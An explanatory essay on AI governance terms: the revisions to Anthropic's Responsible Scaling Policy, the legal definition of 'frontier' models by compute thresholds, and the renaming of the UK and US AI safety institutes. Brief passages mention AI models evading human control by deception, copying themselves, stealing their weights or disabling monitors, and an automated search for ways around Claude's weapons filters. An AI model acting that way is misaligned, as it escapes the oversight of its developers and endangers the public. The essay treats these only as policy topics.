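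The other reason was that the highest levels might be impossible for one company to reach. Anthropic cites a RAND report that found security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need government help. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but it thought this would go against the purpose of the policy.

Anthropic also believes that the original RSP worked in important ways. The company says that having to meet ASL-3 led it to build better filters against chemical and biological weapons, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Anthropic is judging its own policy here, but the other companies' frameworks do exist, and it openly acknowledges failures too.

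The argument about competitors has some merit, and ARC Evals had anticipated it in 2023. ARC Evals responded by adding an exception to the promise, whereas Anthropic made the promise itself depend on what others did. Anthropic also acknowledges that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". A company that went ahead without adequate protections would have had to declare an emergency under the old design, but under version 3.0 going ahead is normal unless one of the situations in the appendix applies.

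Some of the old exception survives in the rules for Risk Reports. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, must both approve a report if the company thinks the industry's overall risk is high and relies heavily on the argument that its own share is small. The company also promises to admit when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms. This is close to the candour ARC Evals wanted, but Anthropic does not have to call its scaling unsafe.

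### Had Anthropic ever promised to pause?

Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic by then, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He wrote that his hopes for RSPs had never required "ironclad" commitments. In his view, companies' voluntary practices could serve as a minimum for regulation if governments wanted to act on AI risk, and might be the best anyone could get if they didn't. He also wanted RSPs to connect tests of dangerous capabilities with specific threats, so that people would come to agree on what was dangerous.

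The new laws support what he said about regulation, since legislators took up the idea of a published framework. Anthropic concedes that the hoped-for agreement about risks mostly did not happen.

Part of the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* concerned an earlier explanation of such commitments. One participant noted that this text discussed escape clauses and relied on policy, not voluntary restraint, to reduce risk. Another agreed but replied that the text also included the words "if needed, we will delay AI deployment and/or development". This participant thought it would be odd if those words had meant, without saying so, that a company would delay only if others did too.

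Some critics disagreed that Anthropic had broken a promise, because they thought it had never made one. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long Term Benefit* had already argued that the policy did not strictly require a pause and that Anthropic had misled the AI safety community in how it presented the policy.

Anthropic's own wording supports the view that it made a promise. The changelog in its policy describes the 2024 version as maintaining "our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. Readers could reasonably take that literally. Karnofsky's defence explains why an RSP could be useful without a firm promise, but not why the company used the language of one.

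However, Version 3.0 meets one of the original critics' demands. In 2023 a commenter on Hubinger's post asked companies to publish two policies, one they would follow alone and a stricter one they would follow if others agreed. Campos asked them to state what would be sufficient for safety as well as what they were willing to do. Anthropic now does something like both, in a policy that promises less than before but describes the danger more honestly.

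### What the name now means

Anthropic published four smaller revisions between April and July 2026, none of which restored the earlier commitment. Version 3.1 explained that "doubling the rate of progress" referred to AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. It also stated that the company could still pause whenever it thought fit, even if the policy did not require it. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July and was still current in early December, according to Anthropic.

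The clause in version 3.1 shows how much the meaning had changed. In 2023, outsiders were supposed to be able to learn from the policy when Anthropic would have to pause, but by April 2026 the policy instead contained an assurance to them that Anthropic could pause.

The policy still leads to work that might not otherwise happen. One Roadmap goal was for Anthropic to build an internal system that found ways around Claude's filters against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic judged the result itself, but it had published the target and deadline beforehand, which makes it harder to drop or weaken the goal unnoticed.

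A more serious test came in November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic stated that it had met its threshold for AI research. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The day before, it had published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts a doubling that the company expects as well as one it has observed.

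METR, which in October had criticised another part of Anthropic's August Risk Report, calculated from the report's confidential version that AI progress at the company had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just below the threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. Zinner points out that outsiders cannot properly check the November decision because Anthropic has not published enough of the forecasts behind it.

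Under ARC Evals' original design, a company that crossed such a threshold without the required safeguards would have had to stop. The current policy instead has the company follow its own plans, such as keeping records of all critical development work. According to the filing, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications".

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The company will also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) adds that the company was moving more than 100 employees from building models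 to safety and security work, and might extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

This resembles what an RSP originally promised, since Anthropic delayed development because the protections were not good enough. But Anthropic presented the delay as voluntary, and the competitor clauses of version 3.0 would probably not have required it. Those clauses apply when Anthropic has a clear lead or when all its close competitors have strong protections. Amodei wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

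Journalists called the delay a pause. Amodei (2026) uses "pausing" differently in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he describes stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" and prefers to speak of slowing down and "pacing". He also wants a law to limit how quickly companies can use AI to build more powerful AI, with a waiting period that Nolan puts at perhaps 60 to 90 days. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* that the company had already asked in June for governments to have the power to block dangerous models. Anthropic no longer promises to observe such a restraint alone, but it is asking legislators to impose one on everyone.

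## Frontier AI: a term that set the scope of regulation

A law that makes AI companies publish safety frameworks has to specify which companies it covers. American legislators have done this with the word "frontier", which usually refers to the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, was the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

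### How the term spread in 2023

The earliest use of "frontier AI" is uncertain. In *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (Jacobin, 2024), Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier find uses as early as 2018. Internet activists had already used the frontier image when they named a civil-liberties group the Electronic Frontier Foundation. In May 2023 a paper led by Google DeepMind used "frontier" for models at or above the average level of the most capable existing ones. The models also had to differ from others in scale, design or behaviour, but they did not have to be dangerous.

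That July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) added danger to the definition and proposed that governments set safety standards for frontier models, require developers to report on them, and perhaps license them. Three of the six lead authors worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Eight of the 24 authors listed an affiliation with one of those companies, Microsoft or the research arm of the AI company Cohere. Most of the others came from universities and think tanks. The paper states that its authors and their employers do not necessarily endorse all of it.

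Later the same month, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that later tried to describe red-teaming. It defined frontier models as large models that can do many kinds of task and are more capable than the most advanced existing models. This definition again left out danger, although the Forum's work concentrates on severe dangers. For example, one of its technical reports describes a test in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with a model and some without, so that researchers can measure how much the model helps.

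The British government had set up a Foundation Model Taskforce that spring and renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. In November it held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, which focused mainly on frontier AI. The European University Institute's *Frontier AI power and the public interest* reports that officials behind the summit and a parallel G7 initiative described frontier AI as bringing humanity to a turning point in history. The Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which the government has since renamed.

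The UK therefore adopted a word that AI companies were already promoting, but the timing does not show that the companies persuaded it to do so. Ministers may have had their own reasons for liking "frontier", and academics had also helped to make the term respectable.

### What the 2023 definition covered

Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier AI models as "highly capable foundation models", with the further condition that they "could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". They gave four examples of such capabilities:

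- enabling a non-expert to design and make a new biological or chemical weapon
- producing highly persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals
- carrying out cyberattacks that could cause catastrophic harm
- evading human control through deception.

A 2021 Stanford report used "foundation model" to mean a model that developers train on broad data and can adapt to "a wide range of downstream tasks". The EU's term "general-purpose AI" also refers to a model's breadth. Anderljung and colleagues avoided that term so that readers would not confuse their category with the EU's. Both older terms include models that nobody considers dangerous. For example, a modest language model that a hospital adapts to summarise patients' notes is a foundation model and could count as general-purpose AI, but it is far from the frontier.

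The 2023 definition also excluded dangerous models that can do only one thing. Researchers had used a drug-discovery program to look for poisons, and it identified more than 40,000 candidate molecules, including known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues thought more targeted laws should cover such programs, because their dangers are easier to foresee. The governments' declaration at Bletchley focused on general-purpose models but also mentioned narrow systems whose capabilities could cause harm.

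The word "could" extended the definition to models that had not been proven dangerous. Developers were finding that new abilities appeared unexpectedly as models grew, so a rule that applied only to models with proven dangers might come too late. But this meant someone had to judge how likely a model was to be dangerous before knowing whether the rules applied to it. Some of the paper's authors preferred to define frontier development as any attempt to create new and broad capabilities, which would have avoided that judgement.

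### From a definition to a number

Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that their definition was too imprecise for a statute. Developers need to know before training a model whether the law will cover it. In an appendix, they suggested one simple test, under which a foundation model could count as frontier AI if its training took more than a set number of calculations, such as 10²⁶.

These calculations are mostly additions and multiplications, which engineers call floating-point operations, or FLOP. A common rule of thumb for estimating them is:

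training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

OpenAI trained GPT-3's 175 billion parameters on about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words), which works out to roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. The suggested threshold was about 300 times higher.

A computation threshold is objective, and developers can calculate in advance whether they will cross it because they plan large training runs carefully. Models trained with more computation had also tended to be more capable. At 2023 prices, 10²⁶ operations would have cost around $100 million or more, so any company that crossed the threshold could probably afford to comply with the rules.

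The appendix also identified the main weakness of a fixed threshold. As training methods improve, developers get more capability from the same number of operations, so increasingly dangerous models may fall below it. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that the threshold could fall automatically as models did better on standard tests, much as American laws adjust dollar amounts for inflation.

*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of 101 definitions of advanced AI and related terms, describes a discouraging precedent from the 1990s, when the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers". The initial threshold was 195 million theoretical operations per second. Computers improved so fast that officials had to revise it six times in a decade, and the controls still became less and less effective.

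President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the figure of 10²⁶ to decide which developers had to report to the government. Maldonado points out in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that no model on the market had yet crossed it. The first to do so was Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, in February 2025. Excluding every existing product suited the companies whose employees had helped to define the category, but it also followed from the view in *Frontier AI Regulation* that existing models did not yet seem capable of severe harm to public safety.

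Maldonado writes that the definitions have "no strong technical basis". This criticism is fair when applied to the exact figure, which Anderljung and colleagues offered only as an example. It is less fair when applied to the general approach, because they cited evidence that capability increases with computation.

### Which models the laws cover

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Only "large" frontier developers, with revenue of about $500 million or more, have to publish a safety framework. Smaller frontier developers have a less demanding duty to publish transparency reports, according to an analysis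 by the California State Assembly.

New York's RAISE Act used a similar threshold, but it originally required the computation to have cost at least $100 million and also covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Amendments in March 2026 removed both provisions and adopted California's language. Dropping the cost requirement widened the law, since computation gets cheaper, while dropping distilled models narrowed it. Illinois's SB 315 and a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, also use California's definition of a frontier model.

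The EU's AI Act applies its systemic-risk rules to general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", and doesn't use the word "frontier" for them. It presumes that a model has these capabilities if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. A developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The European Commission can also apply the rules to a model below the threshold, after considering factors such as its test results and number of users.

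Applied to some invented models and one real one, the rules give these results:

| Model | California | EU systemic-risk rule |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose, 3 × 10²⁶ operations, large developer | Frontier model; full duties | Presumed to apply |
| The same model, start-up with $50 million in revenue | Frontier model; lighter duties | Presumed to apply |
| General-purpose, 7 × 10²⁵ operations, large developer | Not a frontier model | Presumed to apply |
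| Distilled from a larger model, 5 × 10²⁴ operations | Not a frontier model | No presumption; designation possible |
| GPT-3, about 3 × 10²³ operations | Not a frontier model | No presumption |
| Program that only designs molecules, any number of operations | Not a frontier model | Does not apply |

New York now uses the same threshold as California to separate frontier models from other models. The answer for the distilled model assumes that the developer counts only the smaller model's own training. Maldonado warns that developers can also shrink a capable model by pruning it, which means removing parts that contribute little. Pruning looks like a weaker loophole in California, because the original training seems to count towards a modified model's total.

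### Capable models below the line

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier of what AI could do, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Citing a clarification by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, backslashN (2026) writes in *backslashN's Shortform* that this figure includes training after the initial stage. These models would therefore remain below the 10²⁶ threshold under California's method, which also counts that later training.

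These Anthropic models fall outside the definitions in California, New York, Illinois and the federal draft. *California SB 53* (2025) says that models from smaller companies, or models "behind the frontier", might one day pose catastrophic risks and require new legislation. But Anthropic is a large developer, and some of these models were at the frontier when it released them.

A commenter on backslashN's post guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10²⁶ operations. If so, Anthropic is still a frontier developer and must publish a framework, but the law does not require the framework to cover its smaller models. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that, under SB 53, a "catastrophic risk" must come from a frontier developer's use of a frontier model. On a strict reading, a Claude model below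 the threshold could help somebody build a weapon without creating a catastrophic risk in the legal sense.

California has no quick way to fix this. The law provides for an annual review of its definitions, but legislators would then have to change the threshold. Europe has more options, because its threshold is lower and the Commission can amend it without a new Act or designate individual models. Any Claude model trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations comes under the EU presumption. Kaplan added only that many used considerably less than 10²⁶, which does not establish how many fall within that range.

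Since June, Anthropic has recommended a stricter threshold of 10²⁵ training FLOPs for large developers. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports McCandlish's view that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone can miss highly capable models. He expects the stricter threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. He also said that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. This claim is harder to check, because OpenAI's agents were responsible for the incident and McCandlish acknowledges that Anthropic does not know other developers' training figures.

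A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. Maldonado cites a projection by Epoch AI, a research group, of about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of them might be unremarkable by then. According to McCandlish, outsiders have generally overestimated how much computation Claude needs, so such projections may be too high. But the law could still miss some of the most capable models while requiring reports and risk assessments for ordinary ones.

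Maldonado would have a federal agency write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. Such a definition would be closer to what people fear, but developers often cannot tell what a model will be able to do until they have trained it, which is the problem that led to the numerical threshold. Kaplan discusses a different measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before its later training. OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed that companies use it to set limits on their own progress. Pretraining loss helps forecast a model's strength, but it does not reflect the reinforcement learning that then teaches the model to write code and solve scientific problems. California's threshold does count the computation used in that stage.

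### Objections to the word "frontier"

Helfrich (2024), in *The harms of terminology*, argues that people should reject the term altogether. She says that "frontier" carries a colonial image and that talk of frontier AI draws attention away from harms that existing systems already cause.

Sanders and Schneier develop the colonial objection with examples from American history, associating the frontier with land grabs, gold rushes and violence against the people already there. They argue that settlers took the idea of territory "up for grabs" as permission to exploit the land. They fear that AI companies will use the same image to present themselves as not subject to any law.

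This worry is reasonable when applied to how executives talk, but it doesn't fit the history of the legal term well. Anderljung and colleagues used "frontier" to identify the models they thought governments should regulate, and legislators have used it the same way. The Electronic Frontier Foundation adopted the image to defend civil liberties, and many readers probably also think of the frontier of research, the limit of what people know how to do. The association may still be harmful, but its unpleasantness is not evidence that the word has changed anyone's decisions.

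The objection about attention has more support in the laws. SB 53 focuses on single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. A model that helped employers discriminate against a million applicants would not qualify. The category has also narrowed since 2023. Anderljung and colleagues listed persuasive disinformation as one of four dangers, but California's examples are weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes committed without human oversight, and models that evade their developer's control. The EU's Code of Practice kept a version of that danger by making companies assess harmful manipulation.

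Supporters of frontier rules answer that other laws should deal with these harms. Anderljung and colleagues called for urgent action on the risks of existing systems and described their proposal as a complement to it. Maldonado points to Colorado's statute on automated decisions, amendments to Illinois's Human Rights Act and California's rules on automated decisions. Such laws apply to the people using a system, who often determine whether it discriminates. The EU's drafters defended their short list of compulsory risks in a similar way. CDT's reply to them applies here too, since some prejudice comes from the model itself.

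Still, California and Illinois have adopted rules on both frontier models and discrimination, which counts against the idea that legislators who worry about the first stop caring about the second. Their example is less informative about research funding or international summits, where time and money are harder to share. The essay *Anticipatory AI Ethics* argues that work on future systems is not a distraction, provided that it stays within what people can reasonably foresee from present knowledge of AI and the society that will use it.

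The strongest practical reason for a narrow category is that it spares small developers. University laboratories and start-ups rarely train models near 10²⁶ operations, and the cost of audits and risk assessments could stop some from working at all. A narrow category also lets regulators concentrate on the models most likely to enable a catastrophe. But Anderljung and colleagues recognised that such rules, especially licensing, could concentrate power in the companies that obtained licences, and that companies' expertise could bias the rules in their favour. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts*, a post by an AI governance researcher, describes "frontier AI" as very helpful for discussing the most advanced models but warns against limiting AI governance to them.

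A high compute threshold is no longer necessary to protect small developers, because California already has a revenue test that could do this. Anthropic's proposal to lower the threshold only for large developers would regulate more of their models without adding duties for university laboratories.

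## From AI safety to AI security: the renaming of government institutes

In 2025 the British and American governments both removed the word "safety" from the names of the bodies they had set up to test advanced AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. A government can rename its own institute much more easily than a legislature can amend a statutory threshold. Politicians announced both changes, so these cases show how politicians use the vocabulary when they can choose it themselves.

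### The British institute

The UK founded its institute in November 2023 with a broad remit. In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers gave its mission as minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. They expected its first tests to cover four subjects:

- abilities that could help people do harm, for example in cybercrime, chemistry or biology
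- effects on society, including bias, loss of privacy and damage to democracy
- how well a system's safeguards and cybersecurity work
- loss of control, for example through a model's ability to deceive its operators or copy itself.

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the new name on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Fortune (2025) reported that the institute had explicitly given up disinformation too, but the announcement does not mention disinformation.

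Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, in *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025), he told MPs that the new name better reflected the priorities its staff had "always focussed on". That claim is hard to reconcile with the founding paper, which listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the things to test. But the paper described plans, and Kyle may have been describing how the staff spent their time. If so, the institute had not done much work on bias and mainly gave up its plan to study it.

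In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the change matched what the public expected of such an institute. His department would deal with bias elsewhere, through its AI assurance work and a programme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge. The EU's drafters made a similar argument when they left discrimination to other laws. Kyle's argument has a similar weakness, because a programme that supports new remedies for bias does not replace an institute that tests the most advanced models.

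Kyle still treated loss of control as a concern. In the same letter, he warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users, and that the country must not ignore them.

Critics focused on the turn towards national security. Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute called it a pivot away from safety (UKAuthority, *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*). The AI Now Institute, an American research group, saw the UK institute's partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory as a sign that the government was becoming interested in military uses of frontier AI (*AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*). The government described the partnership as a way to assess risks, so AI Now's interpretation goes further than the announcement.

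### The American institute

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST, the standards agency. In 2024 the institute signed agreements that gave it access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's major new models before and after their release. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* described the work under these agreements as safety research, testing and evaluation. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, argued that safety fosters innovation. In May 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce announced her plans for a global network of safety institutes.

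Her successor, Howard Lutnick, treated the two as opposed. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. CAISI would still test models for threats to national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also compare American AI with adversaries' systems, check those systems for hidden malicious behaviour, and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

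The word "demonstrable" may exclude loss of control, a risk that those concerned about it want to prevent before anyone can demonstrate it.

| Risk | UK institute, November 2023 | UK institute, February 2025 | US centre, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Included | Included | Included |
| Cyberattacks | Included | Included | Included |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Not named as a priority | Added | Not mentioned |
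| Bias and discrimination | Included | Dropped | Not mentioned |
| Disinformation | Included | Not mentioned | Only as foreign influence through adversaries' AI |
| Loss of control | Included | Kept | Not mentioned |
| Hidden flaws in foreign AI | Not named as a priority | Tests models from any country | Added |

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025) saw a deeper change in priorities, from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competition. The plans for testing support MacKenzie's view, because CAISI stayed within NIST and would continue making voluntary agreements with developers. Carvao's view fits the centre's international role better. Raimondo had wanted a network with other countries'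 institutes, whereas Lutnick told CAISI to resist foreign regulations and secure American "dominance" of international standards. A critic in Tech Policy Press' *Shaping AI standards to protect America's most vulnerable tech innovators* called this an interest in "capture" instead of collaboration.

### How "safety" became linked to "woke AI"

American politicians complained that safety slowed the country down. Vice President Vance told the Paris summit in February 2025 that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety", according to Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025). Politicians also complained that safety work was a cover for left-wing politics. Because "AI safety" had come to include work on bias, anyone who thought that work partisan could object to the whole field. Such critics already had a memorable example in Google's AI-generated pictures of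 Black founding fathers.

This second complaint reached NIST's partners within weeks of President Trump's return to office. In his January 2025 order on AI, Trump had objected to "ideological bias" and "engineered social agendas". In early March, NIST sent a revised agreement to members of the institute's consortium, the outside organisations that help with its research. *NIST Updates Instructions for AI Research, Removing "AI Safety" Focus*, which reproduces reporting by *WIRED*, describes the changes. NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members, and asked them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". The earlier version had encouraged members to help find and correct discriminatory behaviour by models. NIST also dropped a request for tools to trace and label AI-generated content.

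Biometric Update's *As Trump's AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked* made the stronger claim that NIST had told scientists to remove all references to the three terms from their objectives. According to *WIRED*, NIST had removed the terms from its own list of skills. That did not ban members from studying fairness, but NIST no longer asked for it.

In July, Trump signed an order against "woke AI" and said that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models" (Michigan Public, 2025). The order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025), argued that ideological bias makes a model's answers less accurate. One of its examples was a model that refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for people of other races. The order also called the promotion of diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) an "existential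 threat to reliable AI". AI safety researchers use the same adjective for the risk of human extinction. The order applied only to government purchases, because the administration wrote that it should be hesitant to regulate private models but had an obligation not to buy ones that sacrificed truthfulness to ideology.

The administration's AI Action Plan, published the same day, told NIST to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. The stated aims, in AGORA's copy of the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), were to protect free speech and ensure that the government's AI reflected truth and not "social engineering agendas". A commentary from Brookings, a Washington think tank, said this itself sounded like top-down censorship.

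The administration had a reasonable point about accuracy, but its own example undermines the contrast between fairness and ideological bias. A tester can discover that a model treats requests about white people differently only by sending it the same request about several groups and comparing the answers, a method that AI fairness researchers use. The administration changed which biases it wanted people to look for and discouraged a vocabulary that already covered both kinds.

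The plan also recommended research that many people would call AI safety. It proposed a programme, led by the Pentagon's research agency with help from CAISI, on interpretability (working out why a model produces a given answer), control and resistance to attack. The stated reason was that unpredictable models are hard to use in defence, where lives are at stake. The government therefore kept this research on its agenda as a military need, without calling it "safety".

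### What changed in practice

Neither government gave figures for staff or budgets when it announced the new name, so the practical effects are harder to measure than the change in remit. The main threat to the American institute's staff came before the renaming, which Lutnick announced in June 2025. In February, Axios reported that the administration was targeting the institute in its mass dismissal of probationary employees. In *On the US AI Safety Institute* (2025), the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, explains that this category includes newly hired civil servants, who are much easier to dismiss than others. Most of the institute's staff were probationary because the institute was new, so they would have been vulnerable under any name.

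The Alignment Project is the clearest evidence that the British institute did not simply narrow its scope. The institute stopped emphasising bias while it funded work on alignment, which has little to do with fraud or child abuse images and is the problem most closely associated with the older existential meaning of "safety".

The British institute's present mission doesn't contain the word "security" either. The AI Security Institute, now part of the Cabinet Office, says its mission is to give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". In its policy database, the OECD describes the new name as reflecting "a broader mandate encompassing both safety and security risks" (*AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026)). That gets the history wrong, because the founding paper had already put both in scope. But it shows that an outside body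 still regarded this as a safety institute more than a year after the renaming.

### How companies described the same work

Companies adjusted their language to suit the governments they were addressing. Anthropic signed an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. In the British government's announcement of February 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to work with the renamed AI Security Institute "to ensure secure deployment". The same announcement included a new agreement between the government and Anthropic on using AI in public services, so Amodei had a good reason to use the government's vocabulary.

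The change was incomplete. When Trump issued another order on AI in June 2026, OpenAI's Chris Lehane welcomed it as a step forward for national security and critical infrastructure, but also wrote about making sure that AI systems are "developed and deployed safely". IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, called securing AI and open-source software "essential to maintaining trust", keeping "trust", the word IBM had preferred since the 2010s. GovCIO Media's *White House Order Creates Voluntary AI Framework for Developers* quotes both men. These few sentences, written for an official occasion, show that companies can adapt their wording, but they are poor evidence of what the companies' researchers were working on.

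### The June 2026 executive order

By spring 2026 the administration had a new reason to want early access to models, because Anthropic's Mythos could find and exploit previously unknown software flaws without human help. According to The Record's *White House unveils pared-back AI executive order*, officials, with input from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, drafted an order that would have given the government 90 days to test new models. Industry leaders reportedly wanted 14 days. Trump cancelled the signing in May after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, told him that industry feared the order would harm innovation and the country's ability to compete with China.

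The order he signed on 2 June, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set the period at up to 30 days. It creates a voluntary procedure:

1. Officials develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and protects classified systems, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
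3. The developer of such a model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

The order expressly rules out using this section to create a compulsory licence. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the government, besides relying on volunteers, required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

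The order warns of attacks on government and private computer systems, theft of American intellectual property, and criminals who use AI to break into computers. It does not mention biological weapons, discrimination or loss of control, though a memorandum three days later did call for AI used in national security to be "steerable, and controllable". Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, supported testing before release but pointed out that President Biden's order, which Trump had revoked on his first day, had already proposed it.

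The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA lead this work. NIST, which houses CAISI, is only consulted. A year earlier, Lutnick had described CAISI as industry's main point of contact for testing, and its evaluations were supposed to be unclassified. An NSA threshold based on classified tests is much harder for outside researchers to examine.

The order also gave "frontier" another meaning. California counts the computation used in training, while the NSA measures skill at cyber operations. The NSA's test can cover a capable model that falls below a computation threshold, but it would exclude a model that was excellent at designing pathogens and mediocre at hacking.

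### Two meanings of "AI security"

The Congressional Research Service describes the order as part of an apparent shift from AI safety, such as "encoding alignment with human values", to AI security, such as "protecting AI from external threats". However, much of the order is about protecting hospitals, banks and government networks from attackers who use AI, which is the other common meaning of "AI security". Gekker and colleagues deliberately include both meanings in their research agenda.

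"AI security" can mean protecting a model from theft or preventing its misuse, and a system can be secure in one sense but dangerous in the other. Even if a developer guards its model's weights so well that no spy can copy them, a paying customer could still use the model to break into a hospital's records. Another developer might train its model to refuse such requests but store the weights carelessly, so that a thief could copy the model and train the refusals away. Guarding weights takes secure hardware and checks on staff, whereas preventing misuse takes tests of the model's capabilities and filters on what it will do. A minister who promises more money for "AI security" could mean either, and so could a company that advertises it.

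The British renaming shows how the ambiguity can make a change look smaller than it is. In 2023 the institute's founding paper mostly used "security" for the protection of AI systems, including safeguards and model weights. By 2025 ministers were using it for threats to the nation. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus had been on security "from the start", which was true in that it had always planned to test for weapons and cyberattacks. But a reader who compared his remark with the founding paper might think he meant only one of the paper's four subjects. He may not have intended any confusion, and there is no documented case of it sending money to the wrong kind of security.

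Loss of control fits awkwardly into both meanings, because there may be no outside attacker. Gekker and colleagues therefore treat the AI as the attacker, and one of the projects they recommend would study how an advanced system might attack the computers it runs on. This framing works well for a model that steals its own weights or disables a monitor, but less well for one that gives its operators subtly bad advice. Bias remains outside both meanings unless someone exploits it in an attack.

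### "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026, the US government ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, in their letters, reports and websites. The White House argued that the technology had far exceeded what people imagined when they first used the old name. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that the order gives SI the same definition that existing law gives artificial intelligence. That definition includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans, so the new name also applies to a program that estimates when a parcel will arrive.

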